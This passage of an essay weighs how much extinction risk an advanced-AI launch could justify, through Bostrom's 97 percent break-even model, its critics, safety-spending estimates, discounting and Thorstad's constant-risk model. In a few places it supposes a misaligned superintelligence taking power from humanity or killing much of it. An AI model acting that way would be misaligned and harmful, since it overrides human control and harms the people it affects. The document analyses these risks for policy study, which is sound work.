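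For policy, the most important reply from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh is that preventing miserable futures directly is better than hastening extinction. Whatever someone's attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than replacing it with no future at all. Realistic ways of hastening extinction could also make misery more likely. Their examples include war and the rapid development of advanced AI, which might take power from humanity without killing it. This reply answers the practical recommendation, but Pettigrew's ranking would still stand if the only choice were between his two charities.

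### Which benefits curvature can limit

When the benefit is greater wealth, sharply curved utility limits acceptable risk much as a risk ceiling does. At γ = 2, life at today's average American consumption is worth 6 a year, and no life can be worth more than 7. A plan with a total extinction risk of δ is therefore worth at most 7(1 − δ), which is less than the value of life at today's consumption once δ exceeds 1 in 7. This limit applies to the whole plan, however many launches it includes, unlike a ceiling on each decision.

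In Jones's second model, a planner would accept a one-time risk of at most 1 percent if γ were about 4 and AI raised growth to 10 percent, or if γ were about 4.5 and AI made consumption infinite. harsimony puts the values measured in people at around 1.5, which would justify a 17 percent risk for infinite consumption. A ceiling of 1 in 100 million, the yearly figure that Stuart Russell proposed, would require a γ above 4,000, so a limit that low needs a different justification.

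How well curvature limits the break-even risk also depends on the kind of benefit. These figures assume that AI brings only the benefit listed and that consumption would not grow without it:

| Benefit of a successful launch | Break-even risk at γ = 2 | Break-even risk at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite wealth for people at average US consumption | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite wealth for people at half that level | 29% | 31% |
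| Half the death rate, with Jones's discounting | 25% | 25% |
| Removal of a 5% background risk | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as many equally good lives | 50% | 50% |

Raising γ makes the planner more cautious only in the first row. In the second row it makes the planner less cautious, because a higher γ also makes today's poverty count as worse. If AI mainly made comfortable people richer, an expected-value maximizer with sharply curved utility would therefore nearly agree with a defender of a low risk ceiling. If AI cured fatal diseases or prevented other catastrophes, the maximizer could still accept risks above that ceiling.

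## Counting only the people who already exist

Cures for fatal diseases can justify a high risk of extinction because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. How high a risk they can justify depends on whose years count. A person-affecting view leaves out anyone whose existence depends on the choice. If the choice is whether to launch advanced AI, the view leaves out almost everyone born later, because a failed launch would prevent all later births and a successful one would change who has children with whom, and when. In practice, the view counts the roughly 8 billion people alive now.

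In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated what such a view leaves out by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would think the difference between peace and the first war was greater. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

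If only existing people count, the majority is right. The first war kills about 7.9 billion people and the second kills 80 million more, so the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. But suppose the survivors of the first war would rebuild and 10 trillion people would eventually follow them. On an impersonal view, the second step is then more than a thousand times as bad as the first.

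Jones's planner was indifferent between the certain death of 10 percent of people and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The two options are equal for existing people, because each kills 800 million of them on average. Someone who maximizes expected value on an impersonal view would choose the certain deaths, because the gamble also carries a 10 percent chance of losing all future lives. The person-affecting view removes this reason for treating extinction as a special kind of loss, so it counts extinction only as a very large number of deaths.

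### A break-even risk of 97 percent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what this implies for AI systems far more capable than humans. He rejects the common comparison between building such systems and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health.

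His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a successful launch leads to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

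If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − δ) × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The exact length of the longer life hardly matters. Even 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90 percent.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

δ* = 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m, so the value of not launching is q₀/m₀ and the value of a successful launch is q₁/m₁. The formula is the break-even risk from before, 1 − V₀/V₁, with value measured in years of life adjusted for quality. It gives these results:

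| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life half as good as now | Equally good | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Never launch | 0% | 50% |
| 60 years | Never launch | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The middle row is for the case where AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging proves hard to stop. The break-even risk then falls to 33 percent, still far above any proposed ceiling on the risk of ruin.

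These figures treat the thousandth year of life as being as valuable as the coming year. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. In a later model he uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 for life-years, a typical value from health economics. Applying that coefficient to the simple model lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 93 percent for the 1,400-year life and from 33 to 26 percent for the 60-year life. Someone with this level of risk aversion would refuse the coin flip but accept almost as much risk as before for a life 35 times as long.

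A much more important assumption is that, without superintelligence, people would go on dying at today's rate forever. If ordinary medicine, helped by narrower AI tools, reached the same low death rate in 50 years, a person would have a 29 percent chance of surviving until then at today's average death rate. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would be about 430 years, and the break-even risk would be 69 percent. If medicine needed only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 38 percent. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough, or even a good prospect of one, could justify launching much later. But he doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, and the case for a very high break-even risk depends heavily on that probability.

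The model also treats death as the worst result of a failed launch. If one failure in ten instead made people miserable for as long as success would have kept them happy, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 88 percent. If every failure did so, it would fall to 49 percent. Bostrom points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher than 97 percent, perhaps as high as 100 percent. This is plausible only if the survivors do well. If such a system killed half of humanity and left the rest with the 40 years they already expect, launching it would halve everyone's remaining life expectancy.

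### Priority for the worse off

An average hides large differences between people. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one kills everyone. A sick person with 5 years left would gain life expectancy from a launch if the risk of failure were below 80 percent. A healthy young person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the first person gains 7.5 expected years and the second loses 20.

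A planner who counts every year equally would refuse to launch for these two people. But many philosophers and economists accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the planner gives each of the sick person's years triple weight, the gain is worth 22.5 years and outweighs the loss.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the sick are also less able to wait until the technology becomes safer. People in rich countries can wait longer, he finds, because they have more years left on average. Poor countries have younger populations, but this only partly makes up for their shorter lives.

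This argument assumes that the worst off are the people with the worst prospects without a launch. A planner could instead judge this by how each life turns out. If a launch fails, the people with the shortest lives are the children it kills, so priority for the worse off would count against taking the risk. The argument also assumes that poor people would receive the new treatments.

Bostrom considers another view that would favor launching later, the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. Most of the 1,400 years would then have little value. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before her seventieth birthday, and a successful launch would guarantee her all 40. If only those years count and their quality doesn't change, her break-even risk is 10 percent. If life also becomes twice as good, her break-even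 risk rises to 55 percent.

The idea that a life can be full also changes who has the strongest claim. On this view, a 75-year-old has already had a full life and has little to lose from a failed AI launch. Young people have the most reason to wait because they have not yet had a full life, and a planner who gives priority to the worse off should give their interests the most weight.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that usually come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, and it counts against a strict cutoff at 70. But the patients were asked only about a single year, so we can't infer from their answers whether a person's nine-hundredth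 year is worth as much as their fortieth, as the 97 percent figure assumes.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, although much of his earlier writing was about the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but his rough practical suggestion is to move quickly towards the necessary capability and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

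In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the first limitation works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to support. Policymakers may still take the calculations literally, and Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

Bostrom does not appear to have replied to Häggström directly, but he answered similar criticism in online discussions of the paper. He said he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government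 can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction, and the 97 percent figure depends on that indifference.

#### What existing people want

Other critics objected that even existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. Parents want their children to flourish, and many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström similarly complains that the analysis counts people's well-being but almost none of their preferences. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the idea absurd. This is a reasonable guess rather than a survey result.

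Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel out. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. When critics noted that people also want humanity to survive, he agreed and said that this wish belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

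The wish can be added to the simple model without counting future people themselves. Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as S extra years of their own life, and humanity would certainly survive without AI. The break-even risk becomes

δ* = 1,360/(1,400 + S).

If S is 40 years, so that people care about humanity's survival as much as their own remaining lives, the break-even risk falls only to 94 percent. S must reach 12,200 years to lower it to 10 percent, but if AI adds only 20 years of life, an S of 140 years is enough to do so. The criticism is therefore most damaging when the medical benefits are modest. If they are as large as Bostrom supposes, an ordinary attachment to humanity's future makes little difference, and critics must either assume a very strong attachment or adopt the impersonal view.

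#### Who gives consent

A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent, because that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent in his paper.

Another critic complained that the paper leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom denied this, replying that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform whoever decides. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it leaves open what should happen when people disagree, as they would have reason to under the model. In the example with 20 extra years, accepting a 50 percent risk is good for the sick person and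 very bad for the young one. Under majority rule the larger group would decide, while a rule against imposing serious danger without consent would protect the young person even if everyone else voted to launch.

#### Whether a few would gain at the expense of most

A critic bases another objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that δ can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a policy that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that policy monstrous. Yet if future generations matter even slightly, the gamble seems worse, because the policy leaves survivors who could carry on human life. The critic concludes that anyone who rejects the policy should also reject the gamble.

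Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add other considerations. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same. Second, even a fair lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians.

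The point about inequality gives some people a reason to prefer the gamble. The distinction between killing and allowing death helps Bostrom's case less, because it also applies to the choice between launching and waiting. Developers would cause the deaths from a failed launch, but not the deaths from old age that a launch might have prevented. Anyone who gives this distinction much weight should set a break-even risk well below the one in the model. The critic also observed that the same objection applies to the later models, with smaller percentages.

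A few people could also gain at the expense of most if only some received the longer life, whereas the model assumes that everyone does. If one person in ten received it and the others kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years. The formula would then give a break-even risk of 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

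### Why the same view supports spending on safety

The large benefit Bostrom assumes also makes safety more valuable. If a successful launch gives each person 1,400 years, every percentage point of risk lowers each person's life expectancy by 14 years. If only today's 40 years were at stake, it would lower it by about five months. Someone who would accept a 90 percent risk if they had no alternative should therefore be willing to give up a lot to reduce it to 89 percent.

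Two economic analyses find that people alive today have good reason to pay to reduce risk even without such a prize. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley look at catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent and the risk is spread evenly over time, the combined risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. Since at least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of being killed in one during the next decade, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

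Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Even at the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life saved, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

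The weakest part of this calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive from evidence. The program would need to reduce the risk by about 0.08 points for its benefits to existing Americans to cover its cost, so their cautious estimate leaves little margin for error. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which leaves much more. The result also supports preventing catastrophes in general more clearly than it supports AI safety, because most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

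In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. At the $10 million per life he used before, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

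In his model, the best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining one-time risk of extinction, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With a low η of 0.01, a δ of 1 percent and an L of 180, the right side is 0.018, so society should spend almost 2 percent of its income.

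Jones's main calculation uses more optimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve. Jones assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations are given no weight. The calculation then implies that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share drops to 5.9 percent. If Jones also gives weight to a future population the size of the present one, whose members' lives are each worth twice as much as the remaining life of an average person today, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

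Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he had little evidence for some of them. In his slides for a July 2025 talk on the paper, he lists the effectiveness of safety spending as an open question. The safest conclusion is that if spending can meaningfully reduce a risk of around 1 percent, existing people should want to spend much more on it than governments usually spend on anything so speculative.

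Concern for existing people also limits how cautious policy should be. Shulman and Thornley warn that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations could require extreme sacrifices from people today, such as going without cures that very strict regulation would delay or prevent. They think voters would reject such a policy, and they recommend spending only what passes a cost-benefit test or what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future.

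With 20 extra years of life at stake, a person-affecting maximizer and a defender of a 1 percent risk ceiling therefore disagree about launching whenever the risk is between 1 and 33 percent. They can still support the same safety program, because it raises the life expectancy the maximizer cares about and brings the risk closer to the other's ceiling. In Jones's main calculation, the maximizer stops spending at 15.8 percent of GDP because further safety costs more than it is worth, while someone minimizing ruin would keep spending to push the risk towards 0.5 percent. No budget could push it below that, so anyone who holds to Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year would pay for the program and still oppose the launch.

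## Discounting later benefits and harms

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 percent assumes that the last of a person's 1,400 years counts as much as the first. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, for several reasons. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A disaster may also happen before a benefit arrives and prevent anyone from enjoying it. Finally, some people give a benefit less weight only because it comes later, which is called pure time discounting.

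The British government's discount rate combines all of these. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, describe the formula it used until that year:

r = ρ + γg + L.

Here ρ is pure time discounting, g is the growth of consumption per person, γ is the risk-aversion coefficient, and L is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks. The Treasury set ρ at 0.5 percent, γ at 1, g at 2 percent and L at 1 percent, which gives 3.5 percent a year. Freeman and Groom recommended 3 percent, mainly because they subtract half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, in which later benefits would be more valuable. The government adopted the 3 percent headline rate in its 2026 Budget, according to the University of York (2026). Freeman and Groom also recommended 1.5 percent for precautions such as pandemic preparedness, which help most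 when society is in trouble. Both rates include 0.5 percent for pure time discounting.

Only that 0.5 percent matters in a calculation about AI, because γ already covers the falling value of extra wealth, and the chances of death and ruin are included separately as probabilities. Using the full 3 percent as ρ would count these factors twice.

### Is a later harm less bad?

The main argument against pure time discounting is that the date of a harm makes no difference to what a person suffers. If waste from a leaking store kills a child in a hundred years, that child loses as much as a child it kills today. But at a discount rate of 0.5 percent a year, the later death counts for only 61 percent as much. The effect becomes hard to defend over longer periods. At 3 percent a year, one death today outweighs more than 2 million deaths five hundred years from now.

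Defenders of discounting reply that refusing to discount would demand too much of people alive now. Without discounting, a project that brings one unit of benefit every year for a million years is worth a million units, so the present generation should be willing to give up almost that much for it. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent a year, the same project is worth about 200 units. Some add that people may favor their own generation over strangers in the far future, just as they favor their own families, and that a government answers to living voters.

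These are good reasons to limit what people today owe future generations, but weaker reasons to discount later benefits and harms at a constant yearly rate. Caring more about one's own generation is no reason to rank people born in 2300 above people born in 2400. Limiting how much people today must sacrifice can also protect them without treating later suffering as less bad.

Governments have not settled on a value for ρ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives 0 to 1 percent as the plausible range, and the research group CETEx recommended zero in its response to the review. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5 percent but acknowledge that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce.

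The moral objection to discounting is weaker when the later years belong to the same person. Someone who would rather have a good year now than a slightly better one in 2060 may be imprudent, but she isn't being unfair to anyone else. Bostrom's models discount this way because they count only people who already exist.

### Discounting a longer life

With a constant yearly death rate m, a person's chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt). Discounting at a yearly rate ρ multiplies the value of a year lived t years from now by e^(−ρt). The expected value of the person's remaining years is then 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m, so a 3 percent discount rate has the same effect on the total as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly death rate.

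Bostrom's simplest model leaves out discounting, and the following figures are not his but come from adding ρ to that model. At 3 percent, which he treats as a medium rate, 40 years of remaining life are worth 18.2 discounted years and 1,400 years are worth 32.6. The break-even risk becomes

δ* = 1 − 18.2/32.6 ≈ 44%.

At this rate, even an endless life is worth no more than 33.3 years, so immortality would raise the break-even risk only to 45 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk is 72 percent. If AI adds only 20 years of life and doesn't improve its quality, discounting lowers the break-even risk from 33 to 15 percent.

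Discounting can also make a launch look better. Suppose humanity would last 10,000 equally valuable years without AI, and that a successful launch would double the value of the next 50 years but change nothing afterwards. On an impersonal view without discounting, the launch risks 10,000 years of value to gain 50, and the break-even risk is 0.5 percent. Discounting raises the break-even risk because most of those 10,000 years then count for very little, while the 50 better years keep much of their weight.

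| Yearly discount rate (ρ) | Break-even risk: 1,400-year life | 1,400-year life, twice as good | 50 better years for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 90% | 18% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 35% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 44% |

The matching figures of 44 percent are a coincidence, but they show that discounting can eliminate a large difference in acceptable risk. Without discounting, an expected-value maximizer would accept almost any risk for the longer life and almost none for the 50 better years. At a 3 percent discount rate, they would accept the same risk for both. The moral objection applies most strongly to the last column, where nearly all the discounted years belong to people not yet born.

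### Whether impatience favors an earlier launch

Bostrom finds that discounting later benefits and harms favors launching later when a launch affects only how long people live. The centuries of extra life come late and lose most of their value, while the risk of dying in a failed launch comes early and is barely discounted. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice in some borderline cases changes from launching at once to waiting a while, and where waiting was already best, the best delay becomes longer.

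The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is much better, because waiting then also postpones the better life. In the simple model, launching now gives the coming year an expected value of (1 − δ)q₁, and waiting gives it q₀, where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before a launch and after a successful one. The more someone discounts, the more the coming year matters to them. If q₁ equals q₀, a launch can only make that year worse in expectation, so discounting always favors waiting. If q₁ is twice q₀, a launch improves that year in expectation as long as δ is below 50 percent, so discounting favors launching sooner.

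The size of the effect depends on how fast safety research is reducing the risk. At a 10 percent catastrophe probability and without discounting, waiting is worthwhile in this model only if the risk is falling by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, that threshold falls to 1.9 points if life after launch is no better than now, but rises to 3.4 points if life is twice as good.

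Discounting matters more if people are unlikely to die while they wait. Bostrom considers a case in which medicine has already lowered the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch. Someone who discounts at 1.5 percent would then wait longer than someone who discounts at 3 percent, especially if the risk from AI is still high after the early gains in safety. He finds that even if nobody died, it could be best to launch eventually, and without an extremely long delay. This requires that life after launch would be much better, that people discount the future to some extent, and that safety keeps improving.

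### How less discounting can justify more risk

For a planner who counts future generations, discounting less might seem to be a reason for caution, since it gives more weight to everything that extinction would destroy. Jones finds that this holds only for some benefits. He returns to the case in which AI brings infinite consumption at once, and compares his original discounting with a much lower rate:

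| γ | Same death rate, original discounting | Same death rate, less discounting | Half the death rate, original discounting | Half the death rate, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

In Jones's model, the value of future years shrinks at a rate k = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the pure time discount rate, b the birth rate, and m the death rate. Births slow the decline because they add people whose welfare counts. Jones first sets ρ − b at 1 percent, then lowers it to −0.45 percent, so births add value faster than pure time discounting removes it. With a 1 percent death rate, k falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent.

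If AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the break-even risk at γ = 2 is

δ* = 1/7 × k/(k + 0.02).

The 1/7 is the gain from reaching the ceiling on utility, and the 0.02 reflects ordinary growth, which would bring people close to that ceiling anyway. AI's advantage therefore comes mostly in the early years, while extinction would also destroy the later ones. As k falls, later years count for more and the break-even risk drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and if k fell to zero, the planner would accept no risk.

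A lower death rate reverses the result because its benefits continue indefinitely. Halving the death rate lowers k by half a percentage point. Under the original discounting, this makes a constant yearly benefit worth only a third more. With less discounting, k falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the same benefit worth eleven times as much and is enough on its own to justify a risk of up to 91 percent.

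Part of this increase comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and after 500 years there are about twelve times as many people as there would otherwise be. He checks whether this matters with the earlier example, in which the number of births is fixed, there is no discounting, and doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

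Permanently faster population growth affects the size of Jones's result but not its direction, although he concludes that it is not important. Suppose births stay fixed, AI halves a 1 percent death rate and nothing else changes. The break-even risk then rises from 25 percent at a pure discount rate of 1 percent to 33 percent at 0.5 percent and 50 percent at zero. Less discounting still justifies more risk, but the break-even risk stays far below Jones's 91 percent. A continuing risk of extinction would lower his figure too, because it limits the future much as a discount rate does.

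### Choosing a period for a rule against ruin

Freeman and Groom advise against relying on ordinary discounting for irreversible outcomes. In a passage on the environment, they recommend using "real options" methods for extinction and lock-in, which put a value on being able to decide later with better information. People who follow a rule against ruin don't discount at all, because they treat a disaster in ninety years as seriously as one tomorrow.

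However, anyone who sets a risk ceiling or minimizes the probability of ruin has to choose a period, so the timing of ruin still matters. If the period is a century, ruin in year 100 counts fully but ruin in year 101 does not count at all. Discounting at 0.5 percent a year is much more gradual, since a loss in year 101 still has 60 percent of its weight.

Whether a policy satisfies a limit on extinction risk can also depend on the period the limit covers. Jones's planner with log utility ran an AI with a 1 percent yearly risk for 40 years. That satisfies a limit of 1 percent per year, but the cumulative chance of extinction is 33 percent. Over a century, the same yearly risk adds up to 63 percent. A limit of 1 percent per century would allow only about 0.01 percent a year if the risk were spread evenly.

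Converting the percentages does not make the two kinds of ceiling equivalent, because a launch may concentrate its risk in a single year. Suppose the world without advanced AI has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin each year. A launch carries a one-time risk of 2 percent, and if it succeeds, it cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 percent. The total probability of ruin from all causes is then:

| Choice | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
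|---|---|---|---|
| Do not launch | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Launch now | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

A ceiling of 0.5 percent per year on the risk of ruin forbids the launch but allows the world to go on without it, while a ceiling of 5 percent per century does the reverse. People who minimize the risk of ruin can disagree too, because they choose to launch only if they look more than about 22 years ahead.

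Under a 5 percent ceiling on risk per calendar century, a developer could take a 5 percent risk in 2099 and another in 2101. Applying the ceiling to every period of 100 consecutive years would prevent this.

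## How large and how good the future would be

Someone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones needs some idea of how many there could be. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars, and supposed that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

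Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. For them, he wrote, the instruction to maximize expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains at least as much, so Bostrom judged a one-point cut in risk to be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

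This matches a rule of thumb called maxipok, which he had proposed in 2002 and restated in 2013. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains, people acting out of impersonal concern should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom's argument therefore starts from expected value and ends in a form of ruin minimization. It has at least five premises:

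1. Possible future people count, and their lives would be worth living.
2. Value keeps adding up as the number of lives grows, and later lives keep most of their weight.
3. If humanity survives the present dangers, it will probably survive for a very long time.
4. The futures in which humanity survives are about equally good.
5. A delay postpones the large future but does not prevent it.

Bostrom allowed for some discounting and diminishing returns. He also accepted that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against speed, and he returned to that case in 2026.

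### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines the premise that a surviving humanity would last. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

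Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, which is worth v, and afterwards faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. The gain is v, whatever r is. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future it threatens is worth less, and the two effects cancel out.

| Extinction risk per century (r) | Expected value of the future | Gain from removing this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points |
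|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | v | 0.005v |
| 10% | 9v | v | 0.01v |
| 1% | 99v | v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 999v | v | v |

These gains are much smaller than Bostrom's. If the risk stays at 1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth one century of human life, which is 1/100,000 of Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

The same model has the awkward implication that pessimism about the long run makes an expected-value maximizer less cautious about AI. Suppose a successful launch brings a benefit worth v and leaves all later risks unchanged. The break-even risk is the benefit divided by the value of the future including the benefit, which equals r, the risk per century. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20 percent risk every century should therefore accept a further 20 percent risk for that benefit, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should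 accept only a further 0.1 percent.

Thorstad also considers futures that improve over time. If the second century from now is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v when r is 20 percent and 5v when it is 2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 495v. Faster growth could rescue Bostrom's argument. At a 20 percent risk per century, the expected value of the future would be infinite if value grew forever at more than 25 percent per century, which is only about 0.2 percent a year. Growth in a finite region must eventually stop, but the future could become very valuable before then.

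One reply to Thorstad is that even a constant risk may be low. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, or almost 10 percent per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If the risk is 1 percent per century instead of 10 percent, reducing this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is worth ten times as much, but eliminating it still gains only v.

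The same critique makes a better point when it quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Suppose someone sees a 99 percent chance that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century and a 1 percent chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. A one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk is then worth about 100v, compared with 0.05v if the risk were certain to stay high. Nearly all of this value comes from a possibility the person considers unlikely. Bostrom's conclusion can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about long-run safety, though people who distrust arguments from small probabilities of huge gains will find it less convincing.

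### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think extinction is likely this century also expect the risk to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, its future could be very long.

Thorstad finds that a later fall in risk can restore much of the value of reducing risk now, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He supposes that risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. The value falls because humanity would probably not survive a long dangerous period even if it survived this century. Its chance of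 surviving ten centuries at 20 percent risk is only 11 percent.

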